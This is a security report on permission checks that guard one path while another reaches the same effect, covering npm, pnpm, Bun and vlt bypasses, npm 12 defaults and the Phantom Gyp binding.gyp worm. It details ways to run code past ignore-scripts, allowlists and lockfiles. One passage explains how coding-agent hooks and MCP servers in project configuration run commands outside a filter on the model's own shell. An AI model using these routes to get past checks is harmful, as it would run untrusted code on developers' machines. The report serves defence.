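# Permission checks that guard one path while another path reaches the same effect

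## What the fault is and how it differs from a broken check

Many programs that run other people's code put a permission check in front of it. A package manager may refuse to run a package's install commands, and an editor may prompt the user to confirm that they trust a folder. Often the check covers one feature, but another feature that nobody thought was dangerous produces the same result without it. Security researchers described this fault in the early 1970s. It has since appeared in package managers, build systems, editors and the AI coding agents that read a project's files and run commands on a developer's machine.

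For example, an invented build tool called Tarn turns a folder of source code into a finished program, following a settings file in that folder. The file can make Tarn run a command in three ways. A `before_build` line gives a command to run first. A `compiler` line names the program that does the compiling, which can be a script from the project itself. A `version` line normally holds a number, but it can also hold a command whose output Tarn uses as the number. A user complains that a downloaded project ran something on her laptop, so Tarn's developers add a prompt that shows the user any `before_build` command and lets her refuse it before it runs. The prompt works when they test it. But if a project puts the same command in the `version` line, Tarn runs it without a prompt.

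### Terms and a definition

An *effect* is the result that a check exists to control. In Tarn, the effect is running a command that the project specifies, with the user's rights. Elsewhere it might be sending a credential to an outside server. A *path* is a sequence of program steps that produces an effect. A *check* is the code that allows or blocks those steps. It may use an allowlist (a list of permitted items, with everything else refused), prompt the user, or refuse outright. An *alternate path* produces the guarded effect without passing through the check.

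Write P(e) for the set of all paths to an effect e, and C for the set of paths that the check covers. The fault exists when

P(e) − C ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one path to the effect lies outside the check. For Tarn, P(e) is {`before_build`, `compiler`, `version`} and C is {`before_build`}, which leaves two paths open. Nothing in the definition depends on how good the check is.

Whether Tarn has a fault depends on how we describe e. If the prompt exists to control `before_build` commands, P(e) has one member and Tarn has only a narrow feature, not a fault. P(e) has three members if the prompt exists to control commands that a project runs without the user's consent. The user who clicks "refuse" almost certainly has this wider description in mind, and people can disagree about whether a bypass counts as a vulnerability only because they describe e differently. P(e) must also exclude paths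 that only the user can take. The prompt has no gap just because she can get the same effect by typing the command into her own terminal.

### Why the fault recurs

Suppose a program has 20 paths to an effect, and each independently has a 95% chance of being guarded. The chance that all 20 are guarded is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and on average one is unguarded. For a 95% chance that all 20 are guarded, each path would need about a 99.7% chance of being guarded.

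This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the 95% and real omissions are not independent. A developer who overlooks one setting that accepts a command will probably overlook similar settings too. If each path has a 95% chance of having a guard, the chance that all 20 have one can be anywhere from 0 to 95%, depending on how the omissions are related. It is 95% if the paths always either all have a guard or all lack one, which is roughly what happens when they all run through one shared piece of checking code. It is 0 if every version of the program misses exactly one path, with each path missed equally often.

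P(e) also grows when someone adds a new path, such as a convenient way to compute a version number, but C stays the same. That person may never have read the code for the prompt.

Ordinary testing does little to expose the gap. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that mistakes that open unwanted access paths go unnoticed in normal use, because users seldom try those paths. Tarn's developers tested the prompt they had written, but they had no test for a prompt next to the `version` line because it had not occurred to them that one should appear there. Saltzer and Schroeder also call preventing all unauthorized use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat.

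### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Tarn violates complete mediation, one of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder offered in place of a proof. It states that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to hold during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Initialization is easy to neglect because a program may read its settings and start helper programs before it reaches any checking code. Saltzer and Schroeder also required a dependable way to identify the source of every request, and they were skeptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If someone's authority changes, the remembered result must be updated.

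A related principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to let something through, which they may never notice. If Tarn had refused to start any process unless a feature had explicit permission, forgetting the `version` line would have broken version numbers, and someone would have filed a bug report within the week.

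Their paper has an example that extends the definition of a path. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could gain access to file X, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change the record of who has access, whether he can change who may change that record, and so on. So a path can have two stages, where the first rewrites the rule and the second legitimately uses the new rule. If Tarn kept its prompt's on/off switch in the project's own settings file, a project could turn the prompt off and then use `before_build` as before.

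The architectural version of the idea appeared slightly earlier, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. It proposed a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for people to analyze and test. The second condition is the same as complete mediation, and the first deals with O'Hara.

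Anderson found a real instance of the fault in the computers of his time. Their hardware could confine a program to its own region of memory, but manufacturers generally applied this protection only to user programs. The operating system most often ran with the protection suspended because it needed access to all of memory. User programs could call operating system services, and in most systems a service could not identify its caller. A program that could not read a location directly might therefore get the operating system to read it. In the notation above, P(e) contained both the direct reference and the reference through a system service, but C contained only the direct one. According to Anderson, the successful attacks depended on an unauthorized reference, made on the attacker's behalf by either his own program or the supervisor (the privileged core of the operating system). A typical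 operating system had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson saw no practical way to validate every control path, so he insisted on a small mechanism.

### How the Common Weakness Enumeration files the fault

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalog of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE. No single entry exactly matches the definition used in this report, but at least four each cover part of the fault.

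The broadest is MITRE's *CWE-693*, "Protection Mechanism Failure", which separates three situations. A *missing* mechanism means the program has no defense against some class of attack. An *insufficient* one stops some attacks, perhaps the most common, but not everything it should. An *ignored* one is in active use, but the developer has not applied it in some code path. Tarn had a missing mechanism before the complaint and has an ignored one after the repair. "Ignored" is the catalog's nearest word for a nonempty P(e) − C.

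MITRE's *CWE-424*, "Improper Protection of Alternate Path", is the closest match to this fault in both name and content. It covers products that do not sufficiently protect all the paths by which a user can reach restricted functionality or resources. Its example is a document-sharing tool with an access setting that kept hidden directories out of listings but did not block direct requests for the files inside them. CWE-424 sits beneath both CWE-693 and MITRE's *CWE-638*, "Not Using Complete Mediation". CWE-638 focuses more on timing. It describes a program that does not repeat the access check at every access, which matters when a user's rights change. Its advice also applies to alternate paths, since it recommends that developers identify every code path that might reach a sensitive resource and, if they can, build one interface that performs the check and require everyone to use it.

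MITRE's *CWE-288* covers cases where the missing check is a login, which it calls authentication bypass by an alternate path or channel. In one reported case, a system locked out anyone who guessed too many passwords through the graphical interface, but not through the programming interface. In the entry's worked example, a chip has a protected register at one address and a mirror of it at a second. The access rule covers only the first address, so writing to the mirror changes the protected value. The corrected code adds the second address to the rule, which closes this hole but would not stop writes through another mirror. The entry's general advice is instead to send all access through a single choke point.

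Vulnerability records are poor evidence of how common the fault is. MITRE discourages using CWE-693 for individual vulnerabilities because the entry is so abstract, yet GCVE's *Protection Mechanism Failure*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 1,377 vulnerabilities under that entry. GCVE's *Not Using Complete Mediation* lists two. The second count is so low because the people who file the records choose other labels. MITRE also notes that researchers have not studied failures of protection mechanisms comprehensively.

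One of those 1,377 records is close to a textbook case. ERB is a templating system for the Ruby programming language, and its templates can contain code, so an ERB object rebuilt from stored data might carry an attacker's code. According to GCVE, Ruby's developers added a guard against this to two methods, `result` and `run`. The vulnerability, published in April 2026, is that three other methods, `def_module`, `def_method` and `def_class`, bypassed the guard.

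### A check that runs but gives the wrong answer

Some bypasses go through the check itself, which makes the wrong decision. If Tarn's developers replaced the prompt with an allowlist of approved `before_build` commands but compared only the first word, a project could put something harmful after an approved word. The check would run and wrongly approve the command. In the set notation, the path belongs to C, and the error lies in the decision. MITRE's entries under CWE-693 include two of this type: incomplete lists of disallowed inputs, and security checks that implement a standard incorrectly.

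Timing causes a different failure. MITRE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* describes a program that checks a resource before using it, even though the resource can change in between in a way that invalidates the result. Suppose Tarn shows the user a script, she approves it, and another process replaces the file before Tarn runs it. The check covered the right path, and its result was correct for the original file, but Tarn ran a different one.

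You can tell these apart from the fault by replacing the check, in thought or in a test build, with one that always refuses. If the harmful command no longer runs, its path went through the check, and the problem was the verdict or the timing. If the command still runs, it took an alternate path. With the always-refusing check, the first-word trick and the file swap both stop working, but the command in Tarn's `version` line still runs. Developers can therefore spend months improving the code that reads and evaluates commands and leave an alternate path as open as before.

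Remembered approvals are hard to classify. If Tarn records that the user approved a project last month and skips the prompt today, nothing checks today's run, even though the project may have changed. This could be called either a very long gap between check and use or a path ("run with a stored approval") outside C. Either way, it violates complete mediation. The repair depends on whether the stored approval identifies the exact contents the user saw or only the folder they were in.

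### Who attacks, and what the victim does

The attacker in these cases writes files and gets them to the victim by publishing a project, or by publishing or taking over a dependency (a package that other projects pull in). He has no account on the victim's machine and needs no memory-corruption bug. The victim is a developer or automated build server that installs the package, builds the project or opens its folder. The attacker succeeds if one of those ordinary actions has an effect the victim did not agree to, usually running a command with the victim's rights.

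A check at installation is useful between obtaining the files and deciding to trust them. People open a project to decide whether to run it, and a build server may hold publishing credentials that the finished program never has access to. Often, though, a person who installs a package soon runs it, which executes its author's code anyway, so the check only delays that.

Attackers in this position can use several features. An *install script* is a command that a package declares and the package manager runs automatically at installation. *Project configuration* means settings files stored in the project folder, and so written by whoever wrote the project; Tarn's settings file is one. Many editors and agents show a *trust dialog*, a prompt about whether to trust the folder, before such files take effect.

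AI coding agents have added more features of this kind. An *agent harness* is the program around a language model that loads context for the model, gives it tools such as a command shell, and controls which actions may run. A *hook* is a command that the harness runs automatically on a named event, such as the start of a session or an edit to a file. An *MCP server* is a program or service that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A local MCP server is started by a command in a configuration file. If the harness reads hooks or server definitions from project configuration, the attacker can supply commands that run without the model choosing to run them. A filter on the model's own shell commands then covers only one of several ways to run a command.

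The harness also brings back the problem Anderson described, in which a privileged program acts for somebody else. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) propose a security architecture for coding agents in a preprint, *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*. They point out that harnesses and MCP servers run with the user's full authority while reading repositories and tool descriptions that strangers wrote. They borrow the term *confused deputy*, from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, for a program that holds authority from two parties and cannot keep the two apart. Most of the serious failures they list are old ones, such as hooks planted in a repository, or a permitted utility with an option that starts another program.

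Hegelich and colleagues propose checking lower down, at the points where the system resolves a file name, starts a process or opens a network connection, because many different features converge there. They do not claim that every existing harness leaves these routes open, and their argument about design does not depend on the merits of their product. For Tarn, it would mean one check in the function that starts processes instead of a separate check in each of three features. That shrinks P(e) − C, but the check has less information to work with. Unless the rest of Tarn passes down more than the fact that a process is about to start, the function cannot distinguish the user's own compiler from a script that came with the project.

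## How package managers blocked install scripts but not other install-time code

npm is the largest package manager for JavaScript, and it downloads most packages from a public registry of the same name. A project lists the packages it needs in a file called `package.json`. Each of those packages has a list of its own, so a project with ten entries may install hundreds of packages that its developer has never heard of. Packages that arrive this way are *transitive dependencies*. Any package in the tree can declare install scripts under the names `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, usually to compile code or to download a program for the user's operating system. Until July 2026 npm ran all of them by default.

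### How switching off scripts became standard advice

npm knew that a worm could exploit this default long before one did. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, a post on the company's now discontinued blog, described a package whose install script copies itself into a new package, publishes it, and spreads to other packages the victim owns. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates vulnerability reports, published npm's reply. npm argued that any measure short of disabling scripts would mean predicting what an arbitrary script will do, which it thought close to impossible. It left scripts on and planned to halt publishing and remove infected packages if a worm appeared. Users who disliked this could set an option called `ignore-scripts`.

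The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 worked much as the old post had described. A `postinstall` script in an infected package stole the victim's npm tokens, the credentials for publishing packages. It used them to publish infected versions of any package it could reach, which other developers then installed. Koi, a security company, counts more than 700 compromised packages and 25,000 exposed repositories in the November wave.

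Within weeks, security teams had settled on a two-part defense. They turned on `--ignore-scripts`, which makes npm skip every install script and so keeps a worm like Shai-Hulud from starting. They also committed *lockfiles* to their projects' repositories to keep the projects on the versions they had before the infection. A lockfile records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree, along with an integrity hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. On later installs, the package manager recomputes the hash and stops if it differs.

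Koi then looked for ways around both measures and found six in less than a week, in npm and three competitors, pnpm, vlt and Bun. It published them in January 2026 under the name PackageGate. Four let a package run code during installation, and the other two bypassed the lockfile.

### npm let a package choose the program it ran as Git

A *Git dependency* is a package that npm fetches from a Git repository instead of the registry. npm runs Git, a separate program, to copy the repository onto the machine. It then runs `npm install` inside the copy, because the package may have dependencies of its own. This inner install applies the settings in any `.npmrc` file in the copy, and one of the available settings specifies which program npm runs as Git.

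An attacker can therefore publish a repository whose `.npmrc` names the attacker's own script as the Git program. npm fetches that repository with the real Git, but if the package lists another Git dependency, npm calls Git again and runs the attacker's script instead. Koi found that this worked even with `--ignore-scripts` turned on. The victim doesn't have to choose a Git dependency directly, because one can be several levels down in the dependency tree.

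The always-refusing test needs no special build here because `--ignore-scripts` already refuses every install script. The attacker's command runs even with that flag set. The attack also has the same two stages as Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example. The repository first changes the setting for which program npm runs as Git, and npm then makes an ordinary call to Git.

Koi also had evidence that someone had earlier published a demonstration that used this technique to open a reverse shell, a connection that gives a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

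### pnpm applied its allowlist in only one phase

pnpm installs packages from the same registry as npm. Its version 10, released in January 2025, stopped running dependencies' install scripts by default, well before npm did. Users could permit particular packages through an allowlist called `onlyBuiltDependencies`, and if they configured nothing, pnpm used an empty list.

pnpm consulted this list in its build phase, when the packages are already on disk and their install scripts would normally run. Git dependencies need work earlier than that. A repository usually holds source code and not the finished package that an author would upload to the registry, so pnpm prepared the package during its fetch phase. That meant running its `prepare`, `prepublish` and `prepack` scripts. The advisory in GCVE's *pnpm v10+ Bypass "Dependency lifecycle scripts execution disabled by default"* (2026) traces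 the fault to the function that does the preparing. Before running anything, it looked at an older general switch, `ignoreScripts`, which was off by default and had no connection to the allowlist. It never looked at the allowlist.

In the notation of the previous section, P(e) contained scripts run in the build and fetch phases, but C contained only those run in the build phase. The new default, which pnpm had introduced for safety, therefore did not protect users on the fetch path. The code in the advisory suggests that the older switch did protect users who had turned it on.

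Nobody disputed that this was a vulnerability. pnpm's changelog had said that "Lifecycle scripts of dependencies are not executed during installation by default", which describes the effect and makes no exception for Git. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69264* (2026) lists every version from 10.0.0 up to the fix in 10.26.0 as affected and rates the severity 8.8 out of 10. To close the path, pnpm has to apply the user's decision about scripts in the fetch phase as well, since improving the build phase would not have closed it.

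### Bun and vlt had checks that gave the wrong answer

Bun, which runs JavaScript and includes a package manager, also blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the package is on a list called `trustedDependencies`. So that users didn't have to approve popular packages one at a time, Bun came with a default list of 366 trusted names, including `esbuild`, `sharp` and `playwright`. Koi found that Bun checked only the package's name. An attacker could name their own package `esbuild`, host it in a Git repository or at a web address, and add it to another package's dependencies. Bun would then run its install scripts as if they came from the real `esbuild`.

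By the always-refusing test, this is a broken check: if Bun had refused every package, the script would not have run.

The attacker did, however, bypass a second check, the npm registry's control over package names. Only a package's maintainers can publish under a name such as `esbuild` on the registry, and Bun's list of trusted names relied on that control. A package fetched from an arbitrary web address doesn't go through the registry, so anyone can give it any name. Bun therefore belongs with npm and pnpm if the check in question is the registry's, but not if it is Bun's own list. Bun 1.3.5 addressed both checks by trusting the default names only when the package comes from the npm registry.

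vlt, a newer package manager built by former npm engineers, had a plainer mistake. Packages arrive as tarballs, single archive files that the package manager unpacks. Every file in the archive has a path saying where it should go, and a malicious path can climb out of the package's own folder. vlt filtered such paths with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. A caret in the pattern should have marked the start of the text, but vlt's code treated it as a literal caret character. Harmful paths did not match and got through. An attacker could then write files anywhere on the disk that the user could, including over the user's Git program, and vlt would run the replacement the next time it fetched a Git dependency.

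Correcting the pattern fixes the vulnerability in vlt. npm could not be fixed this way, because its code for skipping install scripts contained no mistake. Both attacks end with the package manager running whatever program it finds in Git's place, and a check on install scripts does not affect that step in either tool.

### Lockfile entries with nothing to compare

A lockfile protects a project only where it records a package's hash. The remaining two PackageGate faults involved packages fetched as tarballs from an ordinary web address. For these packages, pnpm and vlt recorded only the address in the lockfile.

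The owner of the server can therefore send harmless code to the developer who reviews the package and malicious code to the build server that installs it next week. The lockfile doesn't change, because the package's address stays the same. Koi pointed out that the owner could also choose victims by time of day or network address, so that most people who inspect the package never receive the harmful version. SecurityWeek's *‘PackageGate’ Flaws Open JavaScript Ecosystem to Supply Chain Attacks* lists pnpm's lockfile fault as CVE-2025-69263 and its script fault as CVE-2025-69264.

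The effect to control here is the installation of contents that nobody has approved, whether or not any code runs at that moment. pnpm checked the hashes of registry packages but not of tarballs from web addresses, so the tarballs were an alternate path to that effect. This was also a failure of fail-safe defaults, because pnpm continued the installation when a lockfile entry had no hash. The natural remedy is to compute a hash at the first download and store it beside the address. However, if the first download was malicious, its hash will match the same malicious contents in later installations.

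Attackers were already using packages of this sort to evade security scanners. PhantomRaven, a campaign that Koi detected in October 2025, put its malicious code in tarballs outside the npm registry, where the scanners did not detect it. Its packages had more than 86,000 downloads.

### The dispute over npm

pnpm, vlt and Bun accepted Koi's reports and released repairs within three weeks, vlt in eight days. npm did not. Koi filed its report on 26 November 2025 through HackerOne, a platform on which researchers report security bugs to companies. On 5 December npm closed it as "Informative", meaning that it saw nothing to repair. It explained that the feature worked as intended and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they choose to install.

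Koi objected that npm had cited documentation for the registry, while the fault was in the npm client on the user's machine. It also pointed out that npm's bug bounty program, which pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities, listed "Arbitrary script execution upon package install with the --ignore-scripts flag" as a focus area. Koi asked for mediation on 8 December, wrote to an npm engineer on the 11th, and a week later told npm that it would publish.

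GitHub, which owns npm, gave SecurityWeek a slightly different account. It defended the design by arguing that anyone who installs a Git dependency trusts the entire contents of the repository, but also said it was working to address the issue.

GitHub's defense would be a good one if users chose all their Git dependencies, because they would at least have picked the authors. But users may not know that a transitive Git dependency exists. Users also set `--ignore-scripts` because they do not yet trust the packages to run anything, so it is odd to reply that installing the packages meant trusting them completely.

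As with Tarn's prompt, the verdict depends on whether the option is supposed to control only the scripts that a package declares or any code that a package can run during installation. The bounty program's wording fits the broader reading better, although "script execution" leaves npm a little room to argue for the narrower one. npm's old reply to CERT/CC helps Koi less than it seems to, because it offered `ignore-scripts` as the way to disable install scripts and did not promise that nothing else would run. But users who adopted the option just after Shai-Hulud wanted packages to stop running code on their machines, and by that standard Koi was right.

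### What npm changed

In February 2026, GitHub described the problem much as Koi had twelve weeks earlier. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* stated that a Git dependency's `.npmrc` could replace the Git program and so run arbitrary code, even with `--ignore-scripts`. The announcement also introduced the `--allow-git` option in npm 11.10.0. When a user sets it to `none`, npm does not fetch Git dependencies and so never reads their `.npmrc` files. GitHub recommended this setting but left the default at `all` to avoid breaking existing projects.

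Git was one of several sources outside the registry. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* describes similar options, added in npm 11.15.0, for remote URLs, local files and local directories. In June, GitHub (2026) listed which options would have new defaults in npm 12, and npm 11.16.0 began to warn users about what npm 12 would block.

Version 12 of npm followed in July, a little over seven months after Koi's report. GitHub's release announcement, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), is dated 7 July, but *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026), a report for the security company Socket, gives the release date as 8 July.

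| What a dependency needs | Setting | Default in npm 11 | Default in npm 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To run install scripts | `allowScripts` | Scripts run | Only approved scripts run |
| To come from a Git repository | `--allow-git` | Allowed | Refused |
| To come from a remote web address | `--allow-remote` | Allowed | Refused |
| To come from a local file | `--allow-file` | Allowed | Allowed |
| To come from a local directory | `--allow-directory` | Allowed | Allowed |

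The block on scripts covers more than `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`. It also covers the `prepare` scripts of Git dependencies and local packages, which pnpm had overlooked, and the compilation that npm starts automatically when a package contains a `binding.gyp` file, even though the package declares no script.

GitHub fixed the Git path by making npm refuse Git dependencies by default. The announcements mention no change to the setting that names the Git program, or to how npm reads a dependency's `.npmrc`. A project that sets `--allow-git` back to `all` because it needs one Git dependency therefore probably reopens the old path for every Git dependency in its tree. Refusing all Git dependencies also closes any similar paths through them that nobody has found yet.

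Refusing whole features also blocks legitimate uses, and some projects will turn the features back on. *JSR* is a second registry for JavaScript packages, and npm fetches JSR packages as tarballs from JSR's own web address. *npm 12 stops running your dependencies' code*, a developer's blog post, explains that npm 12 treats these as remote packages and refuses them. A narrower setting permits only the remote packages that the project itself lists. If one of those depends on another JSR package, the project has to permit remote packages from anywhere, and loses the protection against campaigns like PhantomRaven. The developer decided to move his packages off JSR.

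npm 12 also ignores any `npm-shrinkwrap.json` file included in a package. Earlier versions took part of the dependency tree from that file, which let package authors influence the lockfile.

### Gaps in the new check

npm's developers found the same fault in the new check while they were building it. The maintainer owlstronaut, in *[BUG] v12*, reported that the pre-release version did not apply the script policy to packages installed from a local folder. Such a package could run its `postinstall` script whether the user had approved it, made no decision or explicitly denied it. An explicit denial is the closest a user can get to a check that always refuses.

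The maintainers wanted this gap closed before the release. npm's change list for version 12 includes a later entry titled "close three enforcement gaps", and Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* demonstrates the finished version blocking a local package's install script. Local packages are a minor risk compared with registry packages, since the attacker has to get files onto the machine first. Still, the developers missed a path while working on exactly this problem, a few months after PackageGate.

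Other omissions had milder consequences. Five commands besides `npm install`, including `prune` and `uninstall`, did not read the policy until npm (2026) merged a fix on 2 June. The policy produced only warnings at that time, so the likely harm was a wrong warning. A day later, the maintainers merged *feat: block unreviewed install scripts by default* (JamieMagee, 2026), which changed the default.

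The option for remote packages needed an exception because npm also downloads registry packages as tarballs from a web address. The developers first exempted registry tarballs, then had to add a check that the address really belonged to the registry, since an attacker can try to disguise a package to fit an exception.

npm avoided Bun's mistake. The code that matches packages against the allowlist, as npm described it when the first phase landed, distinguishes registry packages from those that come from Git, a local file or a remote tarball. An approval for the registry's `esbuild` should therefore not extend to a package of the same name from elsewhere. npm's *feat: allowScripts tooling and inBundle hardening* deals with a subtler version of the problem. Some packages carry copies of other packages inside their own tarball, and the author of the outer package controls what is in those copies.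 npm treats them as unreviewed.

Nobody appears to have published a way around the finished version 12 defaults, and the first two patch releases changed none of them. The defaults have been in use for only a few months, so the lack of a published bypass is weak evidence that none exists. pnpm's allowlist had been out for about a year when its advisory appeared.

### What an approval covers

Developers have to approve the install scripts their project needs, and npm stores each approval in `package.json`. According to npm's documentation, an approval covers only one version of a package by default, so it does not apply if an attacker steals the maintainer's credentials and publishes a new version with a malicious script. A denial covers every version.

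Checkmarx, which sells security software, warns that an approved package can turn malicious later and will then run its script because the organization trusts it. By default, this can happen only if someone also approves the new version, but npm lets users approve a package by name alone, in which case no further approval is needed. The more realistic danger is careless approval. One command approves every waiting script at once, and developers whose builds have just stopped working have a good reason to use it. Careful reviewers still have to open the package because, as Gooding notes, npm's review command shows which command each script would run but not what that command does, such as which files it reads or whether it contacts a server.

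npm skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and finishes the installation normally. This eases the upgrade, but a warning in a build server's log may go unread for months. Packages that needed the script to compile a component fail later, when the program tries to load the missing component. The `strict-allow-scripts` setting turns the skipped script into an error.

### What the new defaults leave open

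npm 12 controls what runs during installation. It has no effect on code that runs when the developer starts a program that uses the package. Checkmarx shows how little an attacker has to change: code at the top level of a JavaScript file runs as soon as another program imports the file, so the command from an install script works there too. In September 2026 an attacker did something close to this. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports, he published a malicious version of a package that runs as an MCP server, and his code ran when someone launched the server. Systems that had installed the package without starting it did not run the code.

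Whether this counts as a bypass again depends on which effect the check is meant to prevent. The new npm defaults aren't meant to control imported code, so strictly speaking they leave no path unguarded. But that code can still send a developer's credentials to someone else's server. The defaults do protect machines that install a package but never run it.

Some practitioners think this protection came too late. ReversingLabs quotes Waseem Ahmed saying that attackers are already moving past installation. But some attacks since July have still used install scripts. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* describes four packages that used a `preinstall` script to start a known Shai-Hulud payload, 111 days after a wave in May. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that on 8 October researchers caught another malicious `preinstall` script in a release of a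 package for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents. Presumably, enough machines still run such scripts for attackers to keep using them.

The npm 12 default protects only people who have that version, and many developers use whichever npm came with their copy of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The npm team hoped to bring version 12 to the Node.js releases already in wide use, but that was the Node.js team's decision. A machine can also have more than one copy of npm. The blog post on npm 12 gives the example of semantic-release, a publishing tool that includes its own copy of npm 11. The allowlist in `package.json` does not block anything when an older npm reads the project.

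The new defaults apply to a project's dependencies, not to the project itself. The project's `package.json` lists the approved scripts, and its `.npmrc` can set `--allow-git` and `--allow-remote`. This lets a team share one policy, but it also means that if a developer downloads a stranger's project and runs `npm install` in it, the stranger has already decided which scripts may run and whether Git dependencies are allowed.

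## Build systems that run code without an install script

A build tool needs the package author's instructions on which files to compile and which compiler and options to use. In many build tools these instructions can also run commands, although developers seldom think of them as scripts. On 3 June 2026 an attacker used such instructions to spread a worm through dozens of npm packages, none of which declared an install script.

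### How npm starts a build that nobody declared

Some npm packages include C or C++ code, which npm compiles on the user's machine with a tool called node-gyp. The tool reads a file named `binding.gyp` in the package's top folder. According to npm's documentation, a package that contains this file gets a default install script that runs `node-gyp rebuild`. The author doesn't have to declare anything in `package.json`. The npm module that decides whether a package needs this build only checks whether the file exists.

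npm used to recommend this arrangement. An old page of npm documentation told authors to avoid `install` scripts and "Use a .gyp file for compilation".

A package can turn off the default build by declaring its own `install` or `preinstall` script, or by setting `gypfile` to false. The package's author controls these settings, so they don't protect the person who installs it. They also may not always have worked. benwalder (2022), in *npm default install command always runs if binding.gyp exists*, reported that npm 7 and 8 ignored a project's own install script and ran the default build instead.

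An ordinary `binding.gyp` lists source files and compiler settings. Its author can also write a shell command in place of a value, and node-gyp runs the command and uses the output as the value. Legitimate packages use this to find out, for example, where another package keeps its header files. The attacker put a command in the list of source files. The command ran the malicious program, hid that program's output, and printed a made-up file name so that node-gyp would continue without an error. The attacker's entire `binding.gyp` was 157 bytes long. Snyk's *Node-gyp Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) explains that the command ran while node-gyp was configuring the build, before any compiler started, and that the file gave node-gyp nothing to compile.

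### The size of the Phantom Gyp attack

StepSecurity, a company that sells security software for build pipelines, reported the attack and named the technique Phantom Gyp. Its report, *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack* (Likhith, 2026), gives totals of 57 packages and "286+" malicious versions. The versions it lists add up to exactly 286. SANS Internet Storm Center repeats both figures and credits StepSecurity with the name, so its figures are probably not a separate count.

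ReversingLabs also counted 286 versions, but in 56 packages. The totals match by coincidence. Likhith includes two packages that ReversingLabs does not, with one malicious version each. ReversingLabs includes one package that Likhith does not, and one additional version of a package that is on both lists. Together the lists contain 58 packages and 288 versions.

Likhith and ReversingLabs also disagree about how long the campaign lasted. Likhith says it took under two hours. ReversingLabs describes a ten-hour window, although the first and last times it gives are a little over three hours apart.

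The most popular compromised package was `@vapi-ai/server-sdk`, a toolkit for voice AI with more than 408,000 downloads a month. Most of the others belonged to a single maintainer, which is consistent with a worm that spreads through stolen publishing accounts, as Shai-Hulud did.

Likhith installed one of the infected versions on a monitored build server. npm started node-gyp about two seconds after the installation began, and the malicious program was running a second and a half later. Within 14 seconds it had begun uploading stolen credentials.

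### Which checks failed

The checks that read `package.json` failed. Security guides told developers to look there for `preinstall` and `postinstall` entries, and many scanners did the same automatically. Snyk found only ordinary development commands in the infected packages' scripts, such as testing and formatting, so a scanner that rejected every package with a declared install script would still have accepted them. `binding.gyp` was therefore an alternate path around these scanners under the always-refusing test.

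The worm could also get past provenance checks. Likhith found code in it that forged provenance records, which are signed statements about where and how a package was built. Even a genuine record does not describe what the package runs during installation.

It is less clear whether `--ignore-scripts` failed. Likhith advises using the flag against `postinstall` scripts and also blocking automatic node-gyp builds, which could mean that the flag does only the first. npm's definition of the flag supports the same reading, since it mentions only "scripts specified in package.json files", and this build is not specified there. But according to npm's page on the `rebuild` command, which performs the same build steps, `npm install` performs them unless the user passes `--ignore-scripts`.

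npm's code suggests why the flag works. In a change from October 2020, isaacs (2020) has npm look for a `binding.gyp` in packages that declare neither an `install` nor a `preinstall` script. If it finds one, npm adds the default build command to its own copy of the package's scripts, under the name `install`. From then on the command looks like any declared install script, so a switch that skips install scripts should skip it too. Snyk states outright that `--ignore-scripts` blocks the implicit build.

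The flag protected people against Phantom Gyp because npm treats the native build as an install script. But npm runs Git as part of fetching a package, so the flag didn't protect them against the Git path that Koi had found.

The protection ends if the user later builds the package some other way. npm's documentation suggests installing with `--ignore-scripts` and then using `npm rebuild` to choose which packages to build, but `npm rebuild` with no package names builds all of them, including the malicious one. Snyk also warns that other package managers may behave differently.

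### Scanning the build file instead

One obvious fix is for scanners to read `binding.gyp` too. Snyk suggests searching installed packages for the marker that introduces a command in that file. This search would have caught all the packages in the June attack, but the marker is only one of many ways to run a command from a build file.

Makari, in *Wait, binding.gyp Can Do What?*, went through the others. node-gyp runs commands found under any setting, including settings that the attacker made up, so it is not enough to check the few that normally hold file names. It also evaluates the whole file as Python code, having first removed Python's built-in functions to make this safe. Makari shows that an attacker can get those functions back and run a command without using the marker at all. A build file can also:

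- load further settings from a file with any name, which can load another in turn;
- name a script from the package as the compiler, like the `compiler` line in Tarn;
- pass the compiler an option that contains a command, which the build tool `make` then runs;
- declare a build step whose documented purpose is to run a command.

Two other settings files, `config.gypi` and `common.gypi`, take effect if they are present in the package, so the `binding.gyp` beside them can be empty. node-gyp also reads a settings file from the user's home folder during every build. Malware that writes to that file once can run again whenever the user installs a package with a native part.

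None of these works until node-gyp starts, so it is much easier to control that step than to scan for each one, which would take a new rule every time somebody found another. Both `--ignore-scripts` and npm 12, which came out in July, control that step.

Attackers had used the technique again before then. StepSecurity reported that on 26 June somebody published infected releases of an Immobiliare Labs package for every version series its maintainers still supported, all within 30 seconds. These releases also started the malicious program through `binding.gyp`.

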